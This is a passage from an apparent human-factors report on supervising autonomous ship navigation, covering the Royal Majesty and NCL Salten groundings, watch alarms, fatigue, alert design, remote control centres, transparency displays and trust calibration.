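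About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position, and "DR" for dead reckoning.

The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by these positions. Wind and sea pushed the ship off her track by an average of half a mile an hour.

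The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Both devices were now using the same compass and speed measurements, so their positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. The receiver could have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had never connected one. Someone had also left the depth alarm at 0 metres, a setting for use in port, instead of the usual 3 metres. At 3 metres it might have warned the officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

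The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the positions from the faulty receiver, so the chart always matched the electronic map. They read the receiver's screen more than 30 times for these plots but did not notice two labels on it, although they knew what both meant.

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which fixed its position from radio stations on land, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned. The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, they would have been about 14 miles apart at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

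The officers had further chances during the last evening.

| Time, 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appears where the officers expect the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer takes it for that buoy without seeing it; it was probably a buoy marking a wreck |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
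| About 21:45 | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves and heels | The second officer switches to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship grounds | |

The second officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. In a clear case of automation bias, he used the GPS display to explain away the evidence against it.

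The vigilance decrement explains little of this. The error lasted about 33 and a half hours and spanned nine four-hour watches, so relieving officers had repeated chances to find it at the start of a watch. The second officer was not obviously short of sleep either. By his own account, he had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before this one. Complacency is a better explanation, as the NTSB thought that after three and a half years of reliable satellite positions, the officers might have seen no need for a second source.

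The investigators also found that the officers had come to use the position alarm, a backup, as their primary check instead of reading the receiver's status. The probable cause they named included the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the signs, the company's poor training, and deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures. The autopilot's manual had warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it.

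### What a watch alarm can prove

Most larger ships carry a bridge navigational watch alarm, intended to detect when an officer falls asleep or collapses. Under IMO's performance standard, the alarm flashes a light after a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't press a reset button, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and another sounds for the master or a backup officer 15 seconds after that. Some versions reset when they detect movement on the bridge.

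The *NCL Salten*, a conventional container ship with one person on the bridge, ran ashore near Trondheim at 05:06 on 22 May 2025, a few metres from a house. Her track showed that she missed a turn in the fjord and continued straight at 16 knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The second officer admitted falling asleep. Inspectors from the Norwegian Maritime Authority found that her bridge alarm had been off and that her safety management system did not meet requirements.

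Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the captain had gone off watch at midnight and taken the alarm's key with him, so nobody else could switch it on. He told the court that he had forgotten the alarm because he was distracted by a problem with the cargo and the ship's draught. The court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026) reported that July that the second officer denied criminal guilt. These facts come from a port inspection and a criminal case. In July 2026, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's list of *Published reports* had no report on the ship.

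The authority's spokesperson said the accident might not have happened if the alarm had been on. The captain's lawyer argued that the ship's speed meant it could have happened anyway. At 16 knots, the ship would have covered between 0.9 and 3.3 miles between the officer's last reset and the first alarm sound on the bridge, depending on the interval chosen. If he fell asleep shortly before the turn, a 12-minute interval might have been too long. If he had already been asleep for half an hour, the alarm would have sounded well before the turn, whatever the speed.

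A company can take two inexpensive precautions. It can set the watch alarm's interval according to the distance to the nearest danger, which may mean 3 minutes in a fjord and longer in the open sea. It can also prevent the autonomous navigation system from starting while the alarm is off, so protection doesn't depend on one tired person remembering to switch it on.

Smaller vessels may have no alarm. The *Nora Victoria* grounded in 2014 after its skipper fell asleep. In *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (AIBN, 2015), Norway's accident investigators found that the rules did not require an alarm on cargo ships below 150 gross tons, and recommended one.

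Even a working watch alarm shows only that someone pressed a button or moved. It would have made no difference on the *Royal Majesty*, because the second officer was awake, had two lookouts with him and could have reset it all evening while the ship headed for the shoal. A better reset would test whether the officer knows the situation. He or she might have to enter the bearing of the nearest ship as seen from the window, or pick the next planned turn from a list. Frequent questions would become a nuisance, so a company could keep the ordinary button for most resets and ask a question only two or three times an hour.

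The *NCL Salten* case also fits a wider pattern. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, runs a project called STEER on how technology affects seafarers. *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), a press release on the project's first report, states that technology often shifts risk instead of removing it. The researchers reviewed 471 accidents and identified technology as the direct cause of 35. They found failures of safety management in 89% of those 35 and inadequate resourcing in 77%.

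People had misused, misunderstood or ignored the equipment more often than it had broken. The figures don't show how often ships with the same weaknesses arrive safely, so they can't be used to estimate the risk from any one system. But they suggest that an assessor who tests the alarm should also find out who holds the alarm's key.

### Fatigue and the length of the watch

The second officer of the *NCL Salten* had been on watch for five hours when the ship ran aground, at the time of night when people are sleepiest. Someone who is short of sleep may nod off during any dull task, and supervision removes the small jobs that keep a tired officer awake.

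The IMO Code requires minimum crew levels to account for fatigue and hours of rest, for remote operators as well as the people on board, but it sets no maximum watch length. The international minimum for seafarers is 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days. A pattern of six hours on and six off meets this minimum, since it nominally gives 12 hours of rest a day. But officers must also eat, wash and carry out any other duties during each rest period, so they never get more than about five hours of sleep at a stretch.

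In Project Horizon, a European research programme that ended in 2012, officers kept simulated watches for a week. Those working six hours on and six off were sleepier than those working four on and eight off. If autonomous navigation lets a company cut its watchkeepers from three to two, officers could move from four on and eight off to six on and six off, and their work could also become duller. A company should compare the two rosters before counting the saving from employing fewer watchkeepers.

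Staff at shore centres have the advantage that they can go home after a shift and sleep without a ship's motion. But they still work at night, and working ashore doesn't prevent sleepiness at four in the morning.

### Giving the officer something real to do

The IMO Code calls for duties that keep officers attentive but does not specify a method. The available methods address different failures, and some have better evidence than others.

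Good laboratory evidence suggests that shorter spells of monitoring reduce the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching a dial with half an hour of rest maintained their early performance for the whole session. Using this schedule on a ship would require two officers per watch and create 48 handovers a day instead of six. Each incoming officer would also need time to understand the traffic, and if that took ten minutes, the two officers would overlap for a third of every spell.

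A shore centre with several qualified people could rotate them every hour or so between monitoring and other work. An hour is a compromise between limiting the decline in vigilance and limiting the number of handovers, but no experiment described here tested that interval. A ship with one officer per watch can't rotate anyone, so the variety has to come from the work itself.

That work should be navigation. The officer could, for example, take back the task at intervals. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched one of three tasks from manual to automatic and back every ten minutes. They found no lasting harm to performance after the return to manual control. While a task was automated, people noticed only 25 to 50% of the small irregularities built into it, depending on the task.

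This shows that regular manual spells needn't disrupt the work, but not that they restore attention. In another experiment, published in 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people detected more automation failures after ten minutes of manual control. On a bridge, the officer could handle one or two encounters each watch, taking their own bearings and giving the helm orders, in open water and with the system as backup.

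Another option is to have the officer predict the system's manoeuvres. When a crossing ship approaches, the officer says aloud or notes which way the system should turn, how close the other ship may get before the system turns, and how far apart the ships should pass. If the system then does something else, either it or the officer is wrong, and the officer has a reason to look. Endsley and Kiris's experiment with an expert system supports this indirectly, since predicting keeps the officer working out what the ship should do.

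Position checks can also help, provided they use a source independent of the display, which the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* did not.

Some airport scanners add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners attentive. A shore centre could similarly show operators simulated faults that disappear as soon as they respond. This would make use of the finding that people watch a computer more closely when it performs inconsistently, but it wouldn't make the real system less reliable. The method would be risky on a ship's bridge, because an officer might turn to avoid a vessel that isn't there.

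### A second person, or a camera

A second person on the bridge is the surest protection against an officer who falls asleep. In 2004 Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported that a third of the groundings it had reviewed involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. The smaller watches that Kuwahara expects would lose this protection unless something replaces it.

A colleague helps less against automation bias. The 2010 review found the bias in teams as well as individuals. The *Royal Majesty*'s two lookouts did their job well and told the officer about the lights and the discoloured water, but he acknowledged their reports and didn't act on them. The colleague needs an independent view of the situation and permission to call the master directly if the officer doesn't act.

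The master's questions matter too. The *Royal Majesty*'s master asked three times whether the chief officer had seen the first buoy, and once whether he had detected it on radar. He never asked whether anyone had confirmed by eye which buoy it was, though a question like "How do you know it was that buoy?" would have been harder to answer with just a yes.

Cameras are a cheaper alternative to human company. Fatigue monitors, used mainly in road vehicles, measure how much of the time a person's eyelids are nearly closed and sound an alarm when the share rises. Such a monitor might have woken the second officer of the *NCL Salten* sooner than a watch alarm with a long interval. Eye trackers can also record where a person is looking, but not whether they take in what they see. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* looked straight at the labels on the receiver every hour, and a tracker would have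 recorded that as diligent monitoring. A company should treat these devices as protection against sleep, and tell officers what the devices record and who sees the data.

### Alerts that help the officer look in the right place

A supervisor who can't watch everything depends on alerts, but an officer who gets too many learns to ignore them. Seafarers complained to the STEER researchers about excessive alarms. In an invented example, a system raises 40 alerts in a four-hour watch and only one needs action. An officer who silences every alert unread would be right 39 times. An alert would come every six minutes on average, which would interrupt any other work and leave too little time to investigate each one properly. A shore supervisor with three such ships would get one every two minutes.

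Raising the alert threshold reduces nuisance alerts but also makes the system slower to report a real danger. It is better to remove duplicate alerts and those that nobody needs to act on. A company can find these by logging every alert for a few weeks and recording what the officer did about each.

Under the alert rules in the IMO Code, one situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable. If satellite positions fail, for example, the receiver, the chart display and the autopilot shouldn't each sound their own alarm. The design should also keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones, and each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. "Satellite position lost: ship is drifting off track uncorrected" would meet that requirement, unlike the labels "SOL" and "DR".

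Alert sounds should lead the operator to the display that deals with the problem, and only the operator in charge of the task should have to silence them. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should be classed as an alarm, one of the higher alert priorities.

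The Code also requires the master to receive alerts at all times. Taken literally, this could mean waking the master for every minor fault, so the company has to decide which alerts reach the cabin and which only appear on a screen.

Under these rules, the *Royal Majesty*'s crew should have received a clear and lasting warning. But an alert depends on some part of the system detecting a fault, and her autopilot did not detect that its positions were wrong. The NTSB recommended that future bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree, which would have caught this failure. An officer looking out of the window is still the main protection against failures that no designer anticipated.

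### Signs that attention is failing

A manager ashore can't see whether an officer is paying attention, but can find early warning signs in the ship's records and during a few visits to the bridge. These signs are based on the accidents and experiments above, and each can have an innocent explanation.

- The officer often resets the watch alarm only after it sounds, especially in the second half of the watch.
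- The log of position checks never shows a disagreement. Real radar fixes scatter a little, so perfect agreement suggests that someone is copying the satellite position.
- The officer silences alerts within a second or two, before anyone could have read them.
- Safety settings stay where the last port left them, such as a depth alarm at zero.
- The radar stays on one short range for the whole watch.
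- Lookouts report lights or vessels and the log shows no follow-up.
- Calls to the master become rarer after the system arrives, although traffic and weather haven't changed.
- At handover, the outgoing officer reads the traffic off the screen and can't say which ship matters most or what the system will do next.

The last sign is the most direct because it tests understanding. A master can check it on any visit by asking the officer to turn away from the display and describe the nearest danger and the next manoeuvre.

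If a company punishes officers for late resets or slow responses, they will learn to press the button on time, and managers will no longer be able to use the records to spot falling attention. It's more useful to compare the same officer early and late in a watch, or the same route before and after the system came into use, and then change the roster or the duties based on the results.

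## Showing the supervisor the surroundings and the system's intentions

An officer who turns away from the display to describe the nearest danger needs something else to look at. On the bridge, the officer can look out of the window at the sea, but a remote operations centre offers only another screen, which may show data from the same sensors the navigation system uses. The officer also needs to see what the system has detected and what it plans to do, because knowing the traffic isn't enough to judge whether the system is right.

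### What an officer ashore stops noticing

Ship sense is the feel for a ship's motion and surroundings that an officer gets from being on board. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the view outside, the instruments, the ship's rolling, pitching and slamming, and a feel for how the ship responds to the helm. The officer takes in much of this without effort. When the bow starts to slam into the waves, everyone on the bridge knows without reading a number that the ship may be going too fast for the sea.

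| Cue on board | What the officer learns from it | Substitute ashore | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | The sea is getting steeper, or the ship has touched bottom | Motion sensors, a graph, perhaps a vibrating chair | A feel for how much is too much for this ship |
| Sound | The engine has changed its note, or another ship is sounding a fog signal | Microphones | Direction, and faint sounds under the wind |
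| Wide view | A boat is coming up from behind | Several cameras | Fine detail all round the horizon at once |
| Smell | Something is burning or leaking | Smoke and gas detectors | Anything the detectors aren't built to find |
| Weather on the skin | The wind has shifted, or the air has turned damp before fog | Weather instruments | The nudge to go and look |

Some substitutes show more than an officer can see from a window. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, list night-vision cameras, laser scanners, small drones that can fly ahead of the ship, and virtual-reality displays for exploring the data. But a sensor only helps if somebody thought to fit it and somebody looks at what it shows. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, gives an example from railways,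 where traffic controllers' equipment could not show that a train had stopped on a slope.

At a given resolution, a camera with a wider view shows less detail. Suppose a camera covers 90 degrees of horizon in a high-definition picture 1,920 pixels wide. A six-metre wooden boat, side-on and two nautical miles away, is then two pixels wide, and the officer would probably miss it. With a lens that covers 30 degrees, the boat is six pixels wide, but the ship needs twelve of these cameras to cover the horizon, and nobody can study twelve pictures at once. Software can join the pictures into one strip, but squeezing the whole horizon onto a desk-sized screen distorts directions, so the officer can't judge by eye whether another ship's bearing is steady. A bearing scale along the edge of the picture would restore some of that ability.

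Delay matters much more to someone steering than to someone supervising. During a two-second delay, a ship at 15 knots covers about 15 metres, which is negligible for an officer who has 11 minutes to act. With the same delay, a remote controller bringing a vessel alongside at 3 knots sees the quay three metres further away than it is. The controller may also overcorrect, because the picture doesn't respond at once to the joystick.

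A frozen image is worse for a supervisor than a delayed one. If the image freezes for a minute while another ship approaches at a closing speed of 21 knots, that ship will be a third of a mile nearer than it looks. Every image should therefore show how old it is.

Josten warns that delay and low bandwidth widen the gap between what an automatic system does and what its operator expects, but gives no measurements for ships. A centre could find its own limits by repeating one harbour approach in a simulator with slightly more delay each time.

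### Six ships on one desk

The European Union's MUNIN project built a prototype control centre for unmanned bulk carriers. Man and colleagues asked four master mariners and a ship's engineer to work in it for two days.

Each operator watched six simulated ships. The workstation had a dashboard for each ship, a sea chart, a weather chart and a display of the ship's steering and speed. Each dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that something needed attention, and red meant that it needed immediate action. Operators who needed help asked a supervisor, played by a project member, who then called the captain or the engineer.

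The participants worked through two engine faults, a ship that did not give way, a storm in which the automatic rerouting failed, and a harbour approach that ended with a crew taking over on board. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers filmed and interviewed them.

One operator missed an alarm while doing several things at once. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Others had trouble judging how serious a problem was. "Here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines", said one, who asked for cameras and microphones on board. Another recalled feeling no urgency although things were happening fast.

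In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and later admitted calling the captain late. No rule specified when to call. The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, arrived knowing nothing about the situation and had to piece it together from the operator's account and the shared screens.

Man and colleagues concluded that a shore centre should not imitate a bridge. Alarms set to suit an officer on board come too late for someone ashore, who needs extra time to understand the situation. They wanted alarms to show how a problem is developing. Suppose a flag turns red when another ship is predicted to pass within half a mile. It stays green while the predicted distance shrinks from 2 miles to 1, although an officer taking bearings on the bridge would have noticed the trend. A small graph of the predicted distance over the last ten minutes would let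 the operator ashore notice it too.

The trials are better evidence that problems exist than of what causes them. Five people took part after only a few hours of preparation, some of the software was unfinished and faulty, and nobody ran the same scenarios on a ship's bridge for comparison. The missed alarm may have had more to do with the flag making no sound than with lost ship sense. The late call to the captain is easier to interpret. It would have been a mistake on any ship, but the captain of a conventional ship could at least have looked out of the window on arriving.

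### Sharing the picture across a control room

The captain's difficulty is shared awareness, the main subject of Josten's review of 51 publications. The people in a team don't all need to know the same things, but what they know has to fit together. If the engineer knows that an engine will shut down in ten minutes and the operator knows that a crossing ship will be close in twelve, each may understand their own problem perfectly, but only someone who has heard both can see the danger.

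Several of the studies Josten reviewed tested changes to the room or the screens. In a simulated submarine control room, researchers moved the crew from a traditional layout into a circle facing inwards. The crew talked less but completed more tasks, and their communication became more cohesive. In research on nuclear power plants, pairs of operators shared awareness better when they could point at and mark a common display than when they could only look at it. A three-dimensional route briefing helped ships' masters and pilots understand each other's intentions.

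One study found that military rules for speaking over voice circuits limited who exchanged information, even when the consoles made the information widely available.

These results call for caution because much of the evidence comes from submarines, nuclear plants and aviation, often in simulators, and one person screened and coded all the publications. But the remedies are easy to implement. The MUNIN captain would have started better informed if the operator's chart had already been open on a second desk with the troublesome ship circled, and if there had been a written rule for when the operator must call.

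A team can also agree on a picture that is wrong. Josten suggests that the bridge team of the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*, which collided with the tanker *Sola TS* in 2018, fixed on a mistaken view of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it. A large shared screen could encourage the same error, so at least one person in the centre should watch the camera pictures and the plain radar instead.

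### One crossing on three displays

Transparency is how far the navigation system shows what it has detected, what it plans, why, and how sure it is. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), designed displays around the four-part division of tasks, which runs from acquiring information to acting. They expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor. They therefore started with the decision and worked backwards, because they thought a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all.

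Their example is a head-on meeting, but the same layers apply to the earlier crossing. The other ship is now five miles away. In just under three minutes, when the ships are four miles apart, the system will turn the container ship 40 degrees to starboard. This time there is also a small wooden boat that the system has not detected. It lies directly on the new heading, two miles from the turning point.

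The simplest display shows only the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, the letters "GW" for "give way", and the next course and speed. The officer can check that the ship will turn the right way, early enough, and into deep water, but the display doesn't identify the ship that the turn is meant to avoid. Madsen and colleagues showed seven deck officer students even less, just a proposed route on a chart, to see whether they could understand the suggestion from the traffic alone. An officer probably could with one other ship in sight, but with six would have to guess which one the turn was for.

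**The plan and the analysis.** The next display marks the crossing ship in red and labels it as a motor vessel on a crossing course. It highlights in orange any other vessel that matters during the turn, and a ring around the container ship shows which headings are open. The officer can now see whether the system has misjudged the encounter, for example by treating the crossing ship as one that the container ship is overtaking. The wooden boat has no highlight, and the officer can't tell whether the system has classified it as harmless or has never detected it.

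The fullest display puts a green circle around every object the system has detected and lists the state of each sensor. If the ship is about to turn towards a boat that the system has missed, the boat will have no circle. An officer who can see the boat's light from the bridge will then know that the system hasn't detected it. An officer ashore, whose cameras may show the boat as two pixels, is unlikely to notice that the circle is missing.

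| Fault | Plan alone | With the analysis | With everything detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turn leads into shallow water | Visible on the chart | Visible | Visible |
| The system has misjudged the crossing | Only if the turn looks odd | Visible | Visible |
| The system has missed the wooden boat | Hidden | Ambiguous | Visible to an officer who can see the boat |
| The satellite position is wrong but the receiver reports no fault | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

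The last fault is harder to detect than the one on the *Royal Majesty*, whose receiver at least showed a label. Only an independent position check would expose it, so operators cannot use even the fullest display properly if their centre gives them no independent source of position.

### What 34 navigators understood

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of display on 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. The experiment came at the end of a longer project that, according to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, began with a review of 17 published articles. The researchers then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information people need to avoid collisions and to supervise a system that does so.

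The navigators in the experiment interpreted the display of an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. In their design work, they had called a situation complex when something, such as a buoy, limited the ship's choice of manoeuvres. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers measured the navigators' situation awareness, their mental workload and how long they took to understand what the system had decided and planned.

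| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the decision and plan | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

Comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, was an exception to the last column. Transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity, so navigators with a more transparent display understood the system's reasoning well even in difficult traffic. This is the most useful result in the experiment for anyone choosing a display, because officers most need to understand the system when traffic is difficult.

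Reading the system's reasoning took officers extra time. If it takes an extra 20 seconds (an invented figure), an officer with 11 minutes available can easily spare them. In a narrow strait, with the next turn a minute away, it would use up a third of the time available. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the principle where time is short.

Because the participants were real navigators, the experiment is more relevant to ships than most research on transparency. But it measured whether they understood the system, and an officer can understand a plan without noticing that it omits a boat the system failed to detect. The experiment also did not test what happens in the third hour of a quiet night, when the officer may not be reading the display.

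### Why this turn and not another

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. An officer who would have turned less, or slowed down, wants to know what was wrong with that idea. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen manoeuvre with such an alternative. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces these explanations and showed it to four experienced officers.

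The underlying planner tries many combinations of course and speed. For each one it predicts how the ships will move and adds up seven penalties, for things such as the risk of collision, breaking the collision regulations and departing from the planned course. It picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, a second program takes each penalty in turn and calculates

penalty for the alternative − penalty for the chosen manoeuvre.

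The program uses the penalty with the largest positive difference as the explanation and translates it into terms an officer would recognise, such as a passing distance or a rule number.

In the crossing example, the chosen turn of 40 degrees to starboard gives a passing distance of 1.4 miles. The original course gives zero, so the explanation for turning would be the greater passing distance. A turn of only 20 degrees gives 0.7 miles, so the explanation for choosing 40 degrees instead would probably be the same.

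A turn of 40 degrees to port would also give a passing distance of 1.4 miles, but the container ship would then cross ahead of the other vessel, which the regulations say a give-way ship should avoid if circumstances allow. The explanation would cite this rule, a reason an officer would not find by comparing the two distances.

Jose and colleagues showed each officer videos of four encounters, with the proposed manoeuvre, the original route, one alternative and the explanations. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposal. All four officers accepted it in the first two encounters, which each involved one other vessel. One officer declined it in the fourth encounter.

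In the third case, with two vessels approaching head-on, three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the regulations. The explanations couldn't have resolved this, since the planner couldn't contact the other vessels. One officer said that seeing the alternative had helped them accept the third proposal.

The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision, and their ratings suggested that it would slow their reactions. One officer largely ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. These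 responses favour a display that shows explanations only when the officer asks for them.

The study had four participants and no group working without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat that always had the exact positions of the other vessels, so the officers never had to catch a mistake in its data. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the enthusiasm may have been for the novelty.

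A more basic weakness for a supervisor is that the program considers only the penalties on which the chosen manoeuvre does better, so every explanation supports the system's choice. An officer looking for a mistake would learn more from the strongest point in favour of the alternative. The same calculation could produce it by looking for the largest difference in the other direction. A display could then show, for instance, that slowing down would have kept the ship much closer to her planned track.

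### Clutter, compliance and missed errors

Explanations could clutter the screen, and they could make officers readier to accept a turn without making them better at spotting a bad one. The evidence on clutter is mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed earlier experiments in several safety-critical fields. In one, people's eyes rested longer on displays that showed more. In another, reported workload rose, apparently because there was more text to read. Other experiments found no change in workload, or a reduction. Together with the result from the 34 navigators, this suggests that the usual drawback is slower reading, and that a designer can limit it by using symbols on the chart instead of sentences beside it.

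The complaint about errors is more serious. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested it with psychology students who steered a simulated ship away from one other vessel. A decision aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course, and some of its turn advice was wrong. The students knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it failed.

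In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade accounted for passing distance, efficiency and the collision regulations. They followed correct turn advice 72% of the time. When the correct advice was to turn left, against the usual rule, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid did not account for the regulations. Knowing that the aid accounted for the rule seems to have made people more willing to break it when the aid advised it.

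They also followed 68% of the wrong advice, not significantly different from the 72% for correct advice. In the earlier study, people followed 85% of the wrong advice, so there may have been some improvement. But the two experiments used different aids, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the ships passed each other more safely.

The second experiment tested the last part of transparency, showing how sure the system is. Half of the 56 students saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. They followed 61% of the wrong advice and the others followed 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure had no significant effect on how often students followed correct advice, how safely they passed the other ship, or how much they said they trusted the aid.

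The confidence figures may be partly to blame, as a comparison with the aid's real performance on turn advice suggests.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 58%, but the confidence figure on the screen fell by only about ten points. A student who saw 67% on a hard problem had little reason to be much more careful than at 77%. The experiment therefore shows that this figure didn't help, but not whether an accurate one would. A buyer considering a system with a confidence display should ask for a table like this one, based on real encounters.

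Other experiments have had mixed results on whether transparency helps people decide. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a team of unmanned vehicles with a computer's advice, and both performance and trust rose as the advice became more transparent. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people tried to pick out a hostile ship from its movements. The added explanation took them time to process but didn't make them more accurate. Perhaps they could already judge a ship's behaviour well once they were looking at the right ship, so the explanation gave them no new information.

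The closest warning comes from three experiments in nuclear power plant simulators, which Skraaning and Jamieson report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but the experiments didn't find the same benefit when it ran whole procedures by itself. An autonomous navigation system is more like the automation that ran whole procedures, since it carries out a manoeuvre from detection to moving the rudder.

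The sceptical buyer is therefore right to separate understanding the system from catching its errors. The results from the 34 navigators show that a transparent display can improve understanding, but nothing here shows that it reliably helps officers catch errors on a ship. The display is still worth having, because an officer can't find fault with a plan they don't know. But the seller should have to show that officers with the display catch more planted mistakes than officers without it. Until then, the safest things to display are those an officer can check by looking out of the window or at the radar, such as which objects the system has detected.

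### Trust that matches reliability

An officer's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. An officer who trusts the system too much will accept bad turns, while one who trusts it too little will override good ones and be so busy redoing the system's work that they may miss something else. Reliability also changes with the conditions. A system that handles merchant ships well in clear weather may do badly among fishing boats in fog, and an officer who checks it equally often in both is checking too rarely in fog, too often in clear weather, or both.

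The share of advice an officer accepts is a poor guide to calibration. Suppose a system proposes 100 good turns and 10 bad ones. Two officers each accept 90 of the good turns, but the first also accepts 9 of the bad ones, while the second accepts only 1. Their overall acceptance rates are similar, at 90% and 83%. Yet the first officer accepts good and bad turns at the same rate, which gives no more protection than rejecting turns at random.

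Asking officers how much they trust the system doesn't reliably show how often they will follow it, either. In the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, the correlation between students' stated trust and how often they followed the aid ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. Squaring these figures shows that stated trust accounted for between 20% and 45% of the variation in how often students followed the aid, leaving most of it unexplained.

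Attitudes matter when a company introduces a system. Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked mariners and nautical students about theirs in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at pictures of a simple encounter and then of a crowded one, first without and then with advice from a "maritime assistant", which showed how much speed and rudder had counted in its decision.

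Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about statements that it was dependable. Most said its advice had not changed what they intended to do. Trust didn't differ significantly with age or experience at sea, so a company shouldn't assume that its older officers will be more reluctant.

Their written comments are more useful than the scores. Some expected the assistant to give young officers confidence and to free up time for thinking about things outside its data. Others feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", that juniors would never learn to judge traffic, and that a failed sensor or a jammed satellite signal would produce wrong advice.

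Average trust was almost the same in the simple and the crowded encounter. Crowded traffic is harder for any system, so this could indicate poor calibration. But the assistant gave correct advice in both encounters, and people looking at still pictures couldn't learn where it was weak. The survey also can't show whether those who expected to override the assistant would recognise when to do so.

Mismatched trust is easier to find in what officers do. Signs of too much trust include approving every proposal within a second or two, taking no bearings of their own, and checking no more often when visibility drops or a sensor fails. Signs of too little include switching the system off in traffic it handles well, or repeatedly replacing a sound turn with a nearly identical one. Any of these can have a good reason, so it is worth asking the officer before drawing a conclusion. For example, an officer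 who keeps overriding the system near one headland may know about a current that isn't in the system's data.

Officers can't trust the system the right amount unless somebody tells them how reliable it is. Before the first voyage, the company should give them a short list of what the system does badly, with numbers where the manufacturer has them: the smallest boat it detects at two miles, how that changes in rain, and which kinds of encounter it most often hands back to the officer. The list can then be corrected using the ship's own records. If the system has missed three unlit boats in a month on one stretch of coast, the officers on the next watch there need to know.

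## Making sure the officer can take over in time

Knowing where the system performs badly helps an officer only if the warning comes early enough to act on. A takeover, in which control passes from the automatic system to a person, has seven steps. The system detects that it is reaching its limit and raises an alert. The officer notices the alert, builds a picture of the situation, decides what to do and acts. Then the ship responds, which takes a while if it is large.

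The condition for a safe takeover is easy to write down:

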